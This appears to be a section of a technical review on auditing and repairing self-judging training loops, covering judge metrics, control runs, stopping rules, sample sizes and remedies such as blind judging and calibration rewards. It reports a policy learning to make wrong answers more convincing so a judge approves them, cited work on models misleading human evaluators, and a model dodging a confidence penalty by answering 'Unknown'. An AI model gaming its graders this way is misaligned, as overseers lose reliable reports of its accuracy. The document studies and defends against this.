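In every round, the policy answers the anchor questions and the judge grades the answers as it does in training. The auditor checks the answers and grades against the known correct answers and records seven metrics: accuracy, judge pass rate, false-positive rate, judge separation, calibration drift, AUROC and the accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers. The prompts and sampling settings should stay the same across rounds, because a policy that samples less randomly can score higher without having learned anything.

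If the judge changes during training, a frozen copy of the starting judge should grade the same answers. Comparing the two sets of scores helps separate gains due to more lenient grading from gains due to more convincing answers.

Factual questions should allow the policy to reply "I don't know", and the auditor should count those replies separately from mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy on attempted questions as well as on all questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the share of failures in which the model abstained instead of guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the outcomes in one score, where τ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1:

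score = 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one, 0 for "I don't know"

If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − τ, so it should answer only when p is above τ. The example below uses τ = 0.5 and 100 invented questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 53 |
| Wrong | 20 | 42 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 5 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 71% | 56% |
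| Share of failures in which the model abstained | 60% | 11% |
| Total score | 15 | 5.5 |

Accuracy rises by three points, but the number of wrong answers more than doubles because the policy has stopped responding "I don't know" to questions it can't answer.

To test a judge on logic, an auditor can copy a correct solution and plant a single error in the copy. The judge should accept the original and reject the copy. The planted errors should include missing steps and faulty plans as well as arithmetic slips, which are easier to find. The auditor can also test the judge without an answer key by giving it a statement and its negation. If the judge accepts both "some of these keys open the safe" and "none of these keys opens the safe" on the same facts, at least one verdict is wrong. On problems whose steps a program can recompute, the auditor can find correct answers that the policy reached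 by faulty working.

A judge might reject every planted error and still accept the kind of error that the policy has learned to write. Testing with planted errors can therefore supplement measuring the judge's false-positive rate on the policy's own answers, but cannot replace it.

### Control arms

An audit can detect that something changed, but finding the cause requires parallel training runs that differ in one respect. In the most useful control run, the reward comes from known answers. In another, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, the model still grades its answers, but the grades do not affect the reward.

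If no outside reward is available for the second arm, that arm can use a random one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training in which each answer earns 1 or 0 at random, so right and wrong answers have the same chance of a reward. The policy can still change through chance and repeated training, so a change that also appears in this arm is poor evidence that the policy learned anything from the judge.

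| Judge's reward | True reward | Grade ignored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate rises, accuracy flat | Accuracy rises | No change | The judge's reward inflates approval and misses an available gain |
| Pass rate rises, accuracy flat | Accuracy flat | No change | Approval is inflating, but the run is a poor test of whether the policy could learn |
| Pass rate and accuracy rise | Accuracy rises | Accuracy flat | The judge's reward is useful |
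| Pass rate and accuracy rise | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Something other than the reward explains the gain, such as learning the answer format |

The true-reward arm also helps interpret measures that normally rise as a model improves, such as agreement between samples. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, using either majority votes or true answers as the reward. Agreement rose much faster with votes, and accuracy levelled off around step 125, after agreement had reached its limit.

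All arms of the experiment need the same amount of training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that several well-known gains in reasoning shrink when the compared runs have equal budgets. Software errors are another reason to run controls. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in the code for GRPO with which the loss still fell, the reward still rose and benchmark scores stayed stable.

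### Stopping rules

Developers should write down the rules for stopping before the first round, because once they have seen the reward rise, they can easily find a reason to continue. Sumit and colleagues set a rule in advance for choosing which variants of their loop to study further. A variant had to raise AUROC by at least 0.03 over the standard loop and lose no more than 0.01 in accuracy. The variant that trained on each answer only once met the rule with one random seed but missed it on the average of three, so running only that seed would have given a false success.

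A rule that stops the loop only after a statistically significant fall in accuracy favours continuing, because a small audit will rarely detect a moderate fall. It is safer to continue only if the data rule out a fall larger than a margin chosen in advance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a good example of this approach. It compares two ways of rewarding a model for writing code, one with three tests per task and the other with about a hundred different ones. The researchers registered a margin of 1.5 percentage points in advance and trained each version five times. The stricter tests led to code that was 0.20 points better, and the upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, well within the margin. This is evidence that the difference was small, which a result that is merely "not significant" does not provide, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a larger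 one.

The rules for a self-judging loop might be to stop if the false-positive rate has risen by more than 0.10, if calibration drift exceeds 0.05, or if the audit cannot rule out a five-point fall in accuracy. Frequent checks need stricter thresholds. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Dividing the 5% by the number of checks, and using the result as the limit for each check, keeps the overall chance below 5%.

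### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor uses an anchor set of 1,000 questions to compare the starting policy with the policy after three rounds. The first three rows of the table are counts, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 480 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 480 | 470 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 220 | 430 |
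| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Judge pass rate | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| False-positive rate | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Judge separation | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 69% | 52% |

The loop's log would show the pass rate rising from 70% to 90%. The audit shows that almost all the extra approvals went to wrong answers, and that an approved answer is now only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

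Whether accuracy really fell is less clear. Both policies answered the same questions, so the auditor can compare them question by question. Suppose 120 answers went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. With b and c for these two numbers and n for the number of questions, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(220 − 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.015

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.020, from −0.049 to +0.009. It includes zero, so the fall could be due to chance. If only 100 answers had changed, 60 in one direction and 40 in the other, the same 20-question fall would have been just large enough to be statistically significant.

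The change in the gap is much larger than sampling error would explain. The gap is the average of a per-question score, which is 1 if the judge accepts a wrong answer, −1 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. Even without pairing the questions, the standard error of the change is about 0.022, so the 95% interval for the increase of 0.22 runs from 0.18 to 0.26. Under the rules suggested above, this loop would be stopped because its false-positive rate rose, although it narrowly passes the accuracy rule.

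### How many questions are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions that a comparison needs. For one answer per question, a simplified version is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

where δ is the change to detect and d is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table turns the formula round and shows the smallest change in accuracy that each number of questions can reliably detect.

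| Questions | If 10% of results change | If 20% change | If 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8 points | 11 points | 14 points |
| 600 | 3.6 points | 5.1 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,319 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points | 4.2 points |

A five-point fall over 128 questions means about six fewer correct answers. If 26 results change, 16 go from right to wrong and 10 go the other way, a split that 26 coin tosses would often produce. The test would detect a fall of this size only about a quarter of the time. Zhou's smaller experiments used 128 questions, which is enough to establish the large jump in the false-positive rate but not to rule out a moderate change in accuracy. The result on the full set of 1,319 questions is much better evidence that accuracy stayed flat.

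In a test of 600 questions, the most confident fifth contains only 120 answers. The margin of error on the difference between two unrelated samples of that size would be about 9 points, so one such comparison could not have established the 6.7-point fall, from 86.7% to 80.0%, that Sumit and colleagues saw.

Running more seeds solves only part of this problem. It measures how much training runs vary, and here the accuracy of the top fifth had a standard deviation of 3 points across three seeds. But all three runs started from the same model and used the same questions, so a starting score that was unusually high by chance would have affected every comparison.

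Pairing is also harder than for overall accuracy, because the most confident fifth contains different questions in each round. An auditor can handle this with a bootstrap, which draws 600 test questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure for both models. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies. Sumit and colleagues used a paired bootstrap on average precision, a measure that gives most weight to the most confident answers. Average precision fell from 0.782 to a mean of 0.741, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in every seed. This is stronger evidence of harm than the accuracy of the top fifth alone.

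Sampling several answers to each question can also reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that in paired comparisons, sampling answers usually adds more noise than choosing questions, so averaging several answers often helps a great deal.

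Variants of one question add less information than new questions, because a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. Ten rewordings of each of 100 problems may give little more information than 100 questions. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one from the usual formula. An auditor can check for underestimated standard errors with a null test, which audits the same model twice with fresh samples. If the audit shows a significant change more often than its stated error rate, its margins are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this test in its method.

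### Does the answer sway the judge?

Zhou devised a test that can show when a judge is not solving the problems independently. Suppose the judge works out its own answer without influence from the policy's, and accepts only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, which cannot happen more often than it makes mistakes at all. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy when it solves alone

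Both figures must come from the problems that the policy got wrong, which are likely to be harder than average.

Zhou told Qwen3-4B to solve each problem independently and to reject an answer when uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Its error rate when solving alone was about 7%, so independent mistakes could explain only about a tenth of these acceptances. Even if the 7% was an average over all problems, and every error fell on a problem the policy had also got wrong, the limit would be only about 10%.

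Zhou also converts the excess into an amount of information. If the judge follows its instructions and writes its own answer before comparing, the policy's answer must supply at least 2 × (0.719 − 0.07)² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, towards the judge's "own" solution. A judge that accepted everything without reading it would also exceed the limit, so the auditor should also check judge separation.

Passing the test proves little. A judge that solves only 30% of the problems has a limit of 70%, so it could be easily swayed and still pass. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy could also stay under the limit while approving many errors.

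Rewording the judge's instructions is a useful second check. Zhou asked Llama-3.1-8B to grade the same 1,920 programs under a strict and a lenient instruction, then used each set of grades to choose among 16 programs per problem. Changing the instruction from strict to lenient moved the judge's approval rate for the chosen programs from 11 points below the share that worked to 72 points above it.

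### How an anchor set wears out

An anchor set loses value if its questions leak into training, or if developers use its results too often to decide what to do next. For example, if a developer runs 20 versions of a loop and keeps the one with the best audit score, that score is probably partly due to luck and will overstate the version's accuracy on new questions.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares how fast scoring errors can grow when k models are tested on the same n questions. If the models are chosen without using the test results, the largest error is on the order of √(log k / n). If each choice depends on earlier results, the error can reach the order of √(k/n). For 20 models and 1,000 questions, these expressions give about 0.05 and 0.14. The second figure is a worst case. Models that answer most questions the same way are less likely to outscore one another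 by luck, and successive rounds of one loop usually produce similar models.

Using fresh questions for every round avoids the problem but requires many more questions. Measuring accuracy to within five points of its true value in all ten rounds, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 1,200 new questions per round, or 12,000 in total, according to a formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). One set of 1,200 is enough if nobody acts on the results until the end, but then the developer can't use the audit to stop a failing loop early.

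A compromise is to use one set for stopping and keep another for a single final test. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that edit training code and keep the edits that raise a score. Every ten edits in a 300-edit run, a program compared that score with a separate audit score and undid recent edits if the two had moved too far apart. The agent could see that its edits had been undone, but not the audit score. On average, 67% of the gain in the agent's own score also appeared in the audit, and 62% appeared in a final test that nothing in the loop had used. The difference between the audit and the final test was similar for methods that never used the audit, so using the audit repeatedly had done it little damage. These agents got their scores from real tests instead of judging their own answers, but separating the audit from the final test would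 work the same way in a self-judging loop.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a more formal remedy, an algorithm that lets analysts reuse a test set many times with a guarantee against overfitting to it.

### When no exact answer exists

If a program cannot check the answers, people have to judge a random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how the policy's confidence can guide the sampling even when that confidence is badly calibrated. The auditor groups the answers by confidence, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's accuracy by its share of all answers. Suppose 80% of answers are in a high-confidence group and 20% in a low-confidence group, and reviewers find accuracies of 85% and 40%. Overall accuracy is then about 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%, whereas an unweighted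 average would give 62.5%.

Checking only the doubtful answers would miss confident mistakes, which matter most in hidden collapse. Taking equal samples from every group is also inefficient. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5's answers to a hard multiple-choice test, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal samples and 2.46 with samples proportional to group size. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8, so grouping saves some work but is not essential.

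Another approach is to have people measure the judge's error rates on a small sample and then correct its pass rate on a larger one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that rearranges the relation between pass rate and accuracy:

accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / judge separation

This correction can give wrong results in a self-judging loop if the error rates are out of date. In the worked audit, the starting false-positive rate was 0.44 and the separation was 0.52. Applying them to the later pass rate of 0.90 gives an accuracy of 0.46 / 0.52 = 88%, but the true figure is 48%. Accuracy would appear to have risen 38 points when it had fallen two.

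Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure between different models. On biology questions, one judge's separation was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Using the judge's error rates on one model for both could make the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. Reviewers therefore need to label new answers in every round. Even up-to-date error rates give unstable results when separation is low. At a separation of 0.15, a one-point error in the pass rate changes the estimated accuracy by almost seven points.

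Using a judge may not reduce human labeling once its error rates have to be measured. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model on the same multiple-choice test. Measuring the judge's error rates took fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly in only six pairings. Even that comparison left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many labels as checking answers directly.

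For essays and advice, reviewers must first agree on what counts as acceptable, and a persuasive policy may sway them as well as the judge. Zhou cites research in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated them. Reviewers should have sources and enough time to check claims, and should not know which training round produced an answer. They can then measure how often the judge accepts answers they reject.

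## What prevents the collapse or repairs it?

Some remedies correct the judge's verdicts, some correct the policy's confidence, and others bring outside information into training. Fixing one fault often leaves another. For example, rescaling an overconfident model's probabilities does not correct any of its wrong answers.

### Having the judge answer first

The most effective repair in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge, Qwen3-4B, could still see the policy's answer, but it accepted that answer only if the two matched. On 128 test questions its false-positive rate was 0.012, which means it accepted about one wrong answer. The rate was 0.719 when the instructions only told the judge to solve the problem independently. Answering first also helped Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge separation rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

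Hiding the policy's answer altogether worked just as well. On the full test of 1,319 questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers produced before self-play, 1.0% of those produced after it, and 97% of the correct answers. Self-play had made the wrong answers more convincing, but this didn't affect the judge because it never read them.

A judge that accepts only exact matches with its own answer approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same error, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on the problems that the policy got wrong. This limit may not hold if the judge can call two different answers equivalent, because it may then approve an error it did not make. The error rate must also be measured under the conditions of judging. A judge that solves 93% of problems alone might solve fewer with a wrong answer in view, so its error rate when solving alone is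 a valid limit only if the policy's answer does not influence the judge's.

Zhou then used blind solving as the reward in the same self-play loop. In three runs the blind judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen from 0.65 to 0.89. Approval also tracked accuracy in three runs with a Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge. In those runs the blind judge had up to 2,048 tokens for its working and the ordinary judge only 256, so extra reasoning may explain part of the difference. Blind solving stopped the loop from rewarding mistakes, but accuracy did not improve with either policy.

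The judge must also be able to solve the task. On the coding problems, where the judge chose among 16 programs, the gap between its approval and the share of chosen programs that worked fell from 0.378 to 0.227 when an 8-billion-parameter judge first produced its own solution. For a 1.7B judge the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Even a 14B judge had a gap of 0.225. Two working programs need not match line by line, so these judges had to assess the similarity themselves, and the limit for exact matches did not protect them.

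A judge that answers blind can still reward mistakes it shares with the policy. Zhou's judge was much better at the problems than the policy, whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed. In a loop where the judge has no such advantage, its blind answer is just another sample from the policy. Its chance of matching a given answer is then the share of the policy's samples that give that answer, which is the frequency reward described earlier. The policy could no longer persuade the judge, but a wrong answer given by most samples would still spread.

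Essays and advice have no single answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a grading scheme or a set of executable tests, but leaves this for future work.

### Judges that report how sure they are

A judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict, so that a doubtful answer gets a middling reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested such a judge, a model with about 27 billion parameters that their company had built. They asked it whether each answer was correct, averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options, and rescaled the average using two numbers fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, keeping the judge fixed and changing only the reward between runs.

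| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Standard judge with the same base model | 75.5% |
| Judge with a specially trained output layer | 76.8% |
| Known answers | 76.9% |

The standard judge used the same prompt and rescaling procedure, but took its probability from the model's next token. Its ECE on the policy's answers was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the specially trained judge. The 1.3-point difference between the policies they trained could be due to chance, so the better-calibrated judge did not clearly produce a better policy. Neither judge inflated its approval. The specially trained judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 steps.

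These conditions were favourable, because the judge was about 16 times as large as the policy and the policy already solved most of the test problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, although only 17% were. The policy gained 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for training on known answers. The rescaling was based on answers of mixed difficulty and did not suit a set in which most answers were wrong. The judge would therefore need recalibration with new labels if the training loop moved on to harder problems.

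### Remedies for the policy's confidence

Sumit and colleagues compared several ways of protecting confidence in their loop without a judge. Besides training on each answer only once, they tried an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability more widely, and truncated cross-entropy, which ignores tokens that the model already predicts with more than 90% probability. They also tried focal loss, which multiplies each token's contribution to training by

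(1 − p)^γ

where p is the token's current probability and γ sets how strongly the loss discounts confident predictions. With γ at 2, a token at 90% keeps 1% of its usual weight and a token at 50% keeps 25%. In another version of the loop, the model trained on two different samples for each question. In the last, reference answers replaced half of the model's own.

The table shows averages over three seeds after five rounds. The starting AUROC was 0.711. The first ECE column uses the calibration fitted to the starting model, and the second uses a new rescaling factor chosen without labels.

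| Remedy | Calibration drift | AUROC | ECE, old calibration | ECE, label-free rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
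| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and training for one pass kept confidence close to its starting level, but their effects on the overall ranking were small enough to be chance. Training for one pass preserved the ranking among the most confident answers, with an average precision of 0.781, almost the same as at the start, compared with 0.741 for the standard loop. Focal loss and two samples per question clearly improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. Focal loss may have worked partly by weakening the training, since its lead over a loop that trained on half the answers was not statistically significant.

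Label-free rescaling corrected most of the underconfidence. In each round, the researchers chose the scaling factor so that the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. For every remedy in the table, this gave an ECE within 0.010 of that obtained by using the correct answers to fit the factor. Focal loss followed by rescaling repaired both the confidence level and the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop after the same rescaling.

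The method assumes that the model should stay as uncertain, on average, as it was at the start. That was reasonable here because accuracy hardly changed, but it could fail badly in a loop with a lenient judge. If training lowered a calibrated model's accuracy from 57% to 40%, restoring its original entropy would leave its confidence near 57%, about 17 points too high. Calibrating the starting model also requires labels. None of these remedies made the answers more accurate; accuracy ended between 56% and 57% with all of them.

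### When to recalibrate

Huang and colleagues compared three schedules for calibrating models that repeatedly revised their answers: once before the revisions, once after the last revision, or after every revision. Their calibration method trained a small extra network to predict a rescaling factor.

In the April 2025 version of the paper, the best schedule is calibrating after every revision according to the abstract, but calibrating once at the end according to the introduction, results and conclusion. In the detailed results, calibrating once at the end gave a much lower ECE than calibrating at the start or after every revision. For Llama, the latter two schedules left a higher ECE than revising without calibration.

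Calibrating at the start could fail because later revisions change the model's confidence, making the original factor out of date. The poor result for repeated calibration is harder to explain, since that schedule also ends with a calibration step. Huang and colleagues suggest that alternating calibration with revisions weakens its effect. The schedule with the lowest ECE did not give the best accuracy. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose steadily when calibration came first. Llama's accuracy was highest when calibration came after every revision, though it still declined.

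These experiments did not update the weights between revisions, so they are only indirect evidence about training loops. If people use a model's confidence only after training, calibrating the final model once may be enough. If the training loop uses confidence to select data in every round, they would need to check the calibration every round too.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. For this they use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose average is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared several rewards built from such rules. One of them combines a point for a correct answer with the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated confidence c and the outcome:

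reward = 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer, −c² for a wrong one

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the reward is highest when the model states the true probability. The first term grows with p, so the reward also rises when the answer is more likely to be right. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

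| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

The reward must include the point for correctness. Otherwise, a model can earn the highest possible score, zero, by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without that point, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four of their datasets.

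A confidence penalty that is too heavy can also make a model stop trying to answer difficult questions. If the penalty is doubled, the average reward for an answer with accurate confidence is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. If the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. The researchers tested this on questions about supplied documents, after removing some of the documents. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the balanced reward and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and made little difference on another. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

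All these rewards used known answers. A proper scoring rule can only calibrate a model to the labels it receives, so if a judge's verdicts replaced the known answers, the average reward would be highest when the model's stated confidence equalled the judge's chance of accepting its answer. By the end of Zhou's main experiment, this reward would have trained a policy that was 20% accurate to be about 94% confident.

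*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), describes a method that samples several answers to a factual question and measures the model's confidence by how strongly they agree in meaning. It doesn't use stated confidence because a model can give different figures for equivalent answers. Correct answers earn a reward, and every answer also earns a bonus equal to the share of the other samples that agree with it if it is correct, or disagree with it if it is wrong.

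Suppose eight samples contain three matching correct answers and five wrong ones. If the wrong answers are all the same, each agrees with four of the other seven samples and earns a bonus of 3/7, or 0.43. If they are all different, each earns a bonus of 1. Training with this bonus therefore discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer, whereas majority voting encourages it by rewarding agreement whether or not the answer is right.

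Llama's average ECE across four sets of factual questions fell from 0.173 to 0.108, and its average AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.834. Training for correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.186 and an AUROC of 0.767. Qwen and Mistral models also improved. On the dataset used for training, Llama was less accurate with the bonus (27.0%) than with the correctness reward alone (30.8%). The method also needs known answers, and calculating the confidence figure takes several samples per question.

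### Training on right and wrong answers

Supervised training after reinforcement learning can also repair confidence. It improved both the calibration and the confidence ranking of Qwen3-4B in the experiment by Xie and colleagues described earlier. The training data included prompts to answer questions and prompts to judge whether answers were correct.

The model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the researchers trained it on the original solutions from GSM8K, but rose to 94.6% when they trained it instead on correct solutions it had written itself. They suggest that solutions in the model's own style disturbed its existing abilities less.

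Better-calibrated confidence made the model more useful when it could look up documents. Xie and colleagues had it search only when its confidence in a trivia answer was below a chosen threshold. Before the supervised training, most of its confidence figures were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it searched on only from 25% to 31%. After training, the share ranged from 2% to 84%. The trained model could get 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching by searching on 58% of questions. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the experiment does not show how well the repair carries over to new tasks. Further training on the model's own verdicts could also undo the repair.

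Yeom and colleagues built a similar repair into each training round. Their method, EpiCaR, trains the model on its correct solutions, as STaR does, and also trains it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each attempt is correct. The table compares the two methods on the MATH problems.

| Model | ECE, STaR | ECE, EpiCaR | AUROC, STaR | AUROC, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
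| Llama-3-3B | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

EpiCaR improved the ranking for every model, but ECE worsened for the two smallest. On GSM8K, which the models had not trained on, the ranking again improved for all six, while ECE worsened for four. On MATH, ECE fell most for Llama-3-3B, but its AUROC barely changed. The model solved fewer than 9% of those problems, so it may have learned mainly to doubt all its answers. Rescaling can often correct the overall confidence level after training. For Qwen-3-1.7B, it reduced EpiCaR's ECE on MATH from 0.297 to 0.079.

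Accuracy was about the same as STaR's or slightly higher, and better confidence estimates helped when the researchers combined several attempts. With votes weighted by confidence, an 8B model needed 10 attempts to match the accuracy that STaR reached with 30.

EpiCaR based its "yes" and "no" labels on known answers. If the loop's own judge supplied the labels instead, they would be wrong exactly where the model most needed correction.

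### Bringing outside information into the loop

Stopping early is the simplest way to limit the damage. In the DeepMind run, a developer with an anchor set could have kept the version of the model with the highest accuracy. But training with correct answers reached a much higher accuracy, so stopping early preserves a gain without removing the fault that limits it. Stopping at peak accuracy may also be too late to preserve calibration, which can worsen while accuracy is still rising.

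Adding a small share of human examples can keep a loop from drifting. R-Few, a method from December 2025, does this with the questioner and solver of R-Zero. The questioner sees a few human examples when it writes new questions, and the solver trains on both human and generated questions. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored about 3 points higher on mathematics with R-Few than with R-Zero. The questioner can learn from human examples what a valid question looks like, but they don't provide a check on the answers to the questions it generates.

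Mixing in outside answers can also change the model's confidence. In a single run by Sumit and colleagues, replacing a quarter of the model's answers with reference answers left the model 14 percentage points underconfident. Developers who add human data should therefore recalibrate the model afterwards.

Running a program adds information to the training loop that a judge can't get by reading the code. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated some programs more than 90% likely to be correct, but only 74% of those passed the tests. A reward based on the tests would have caught the other 26%. However, a program can pass weak tests and still fail in normal use, so the audit should use different tests from training.

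In mathematics, a calculator could catch the arithmetic slips that Wang found in wrongly accepted answers, but not the faulty plans, which were more common. The arithmetic can be correct even when the plan is to calculate the wrong quantity.

An imperfect outside verifier may only delay the problem. Sumit and colleagues cite research in which training with an outside verifier brought gains at first, but these later levelled off or reversed unless the verifier was perfectly reliable.

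### Choosing a remedy for the task

For mathematics and code, developers should use known answers or tests as the reward wherever they can. If only some problems have known answers, developers can use those problems to audit the loop and calibrate the model. For the rest, the best-supported choice is a judge that solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer and is clearly better at the task than the policy. If the two are about equally good, blind solving offers little more than a vote. If the model's confidence will guide later decisions, developers also need to calibrate the model after its last round of training. If that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, the model also needs labelled examples of its own mistakes.

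With factual text, having the judge answer first keeps it from being persuaded by the answer it is judging, but doesn't supply missing knowledge. A judge that has learned the wrong date will reject the right one. Checking claims against documents from outside the loop and having people label a sample of the answers is safer. Those labels can be used in a reward for both correctness and accurate confidence, as long as the penalty is not so heavy that the model stops attempting difficult questions. Scoring also requires a reliable way to match different wordings of the same fact, since exact comparison would reject many correct answers.

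The evidence is weakest for essays, advice and other open-ended work, where none of these remedies has had a comparable test. Developers can check some parts, such as the figures in a report, the quotations in an essay or the code in a tutorial, but people still have to judge the quality of the whole. If there are too few reviewers to audit each round, the cautious choice is to run only a few rounds and not present the model's confidence as the probability that its answer is good.
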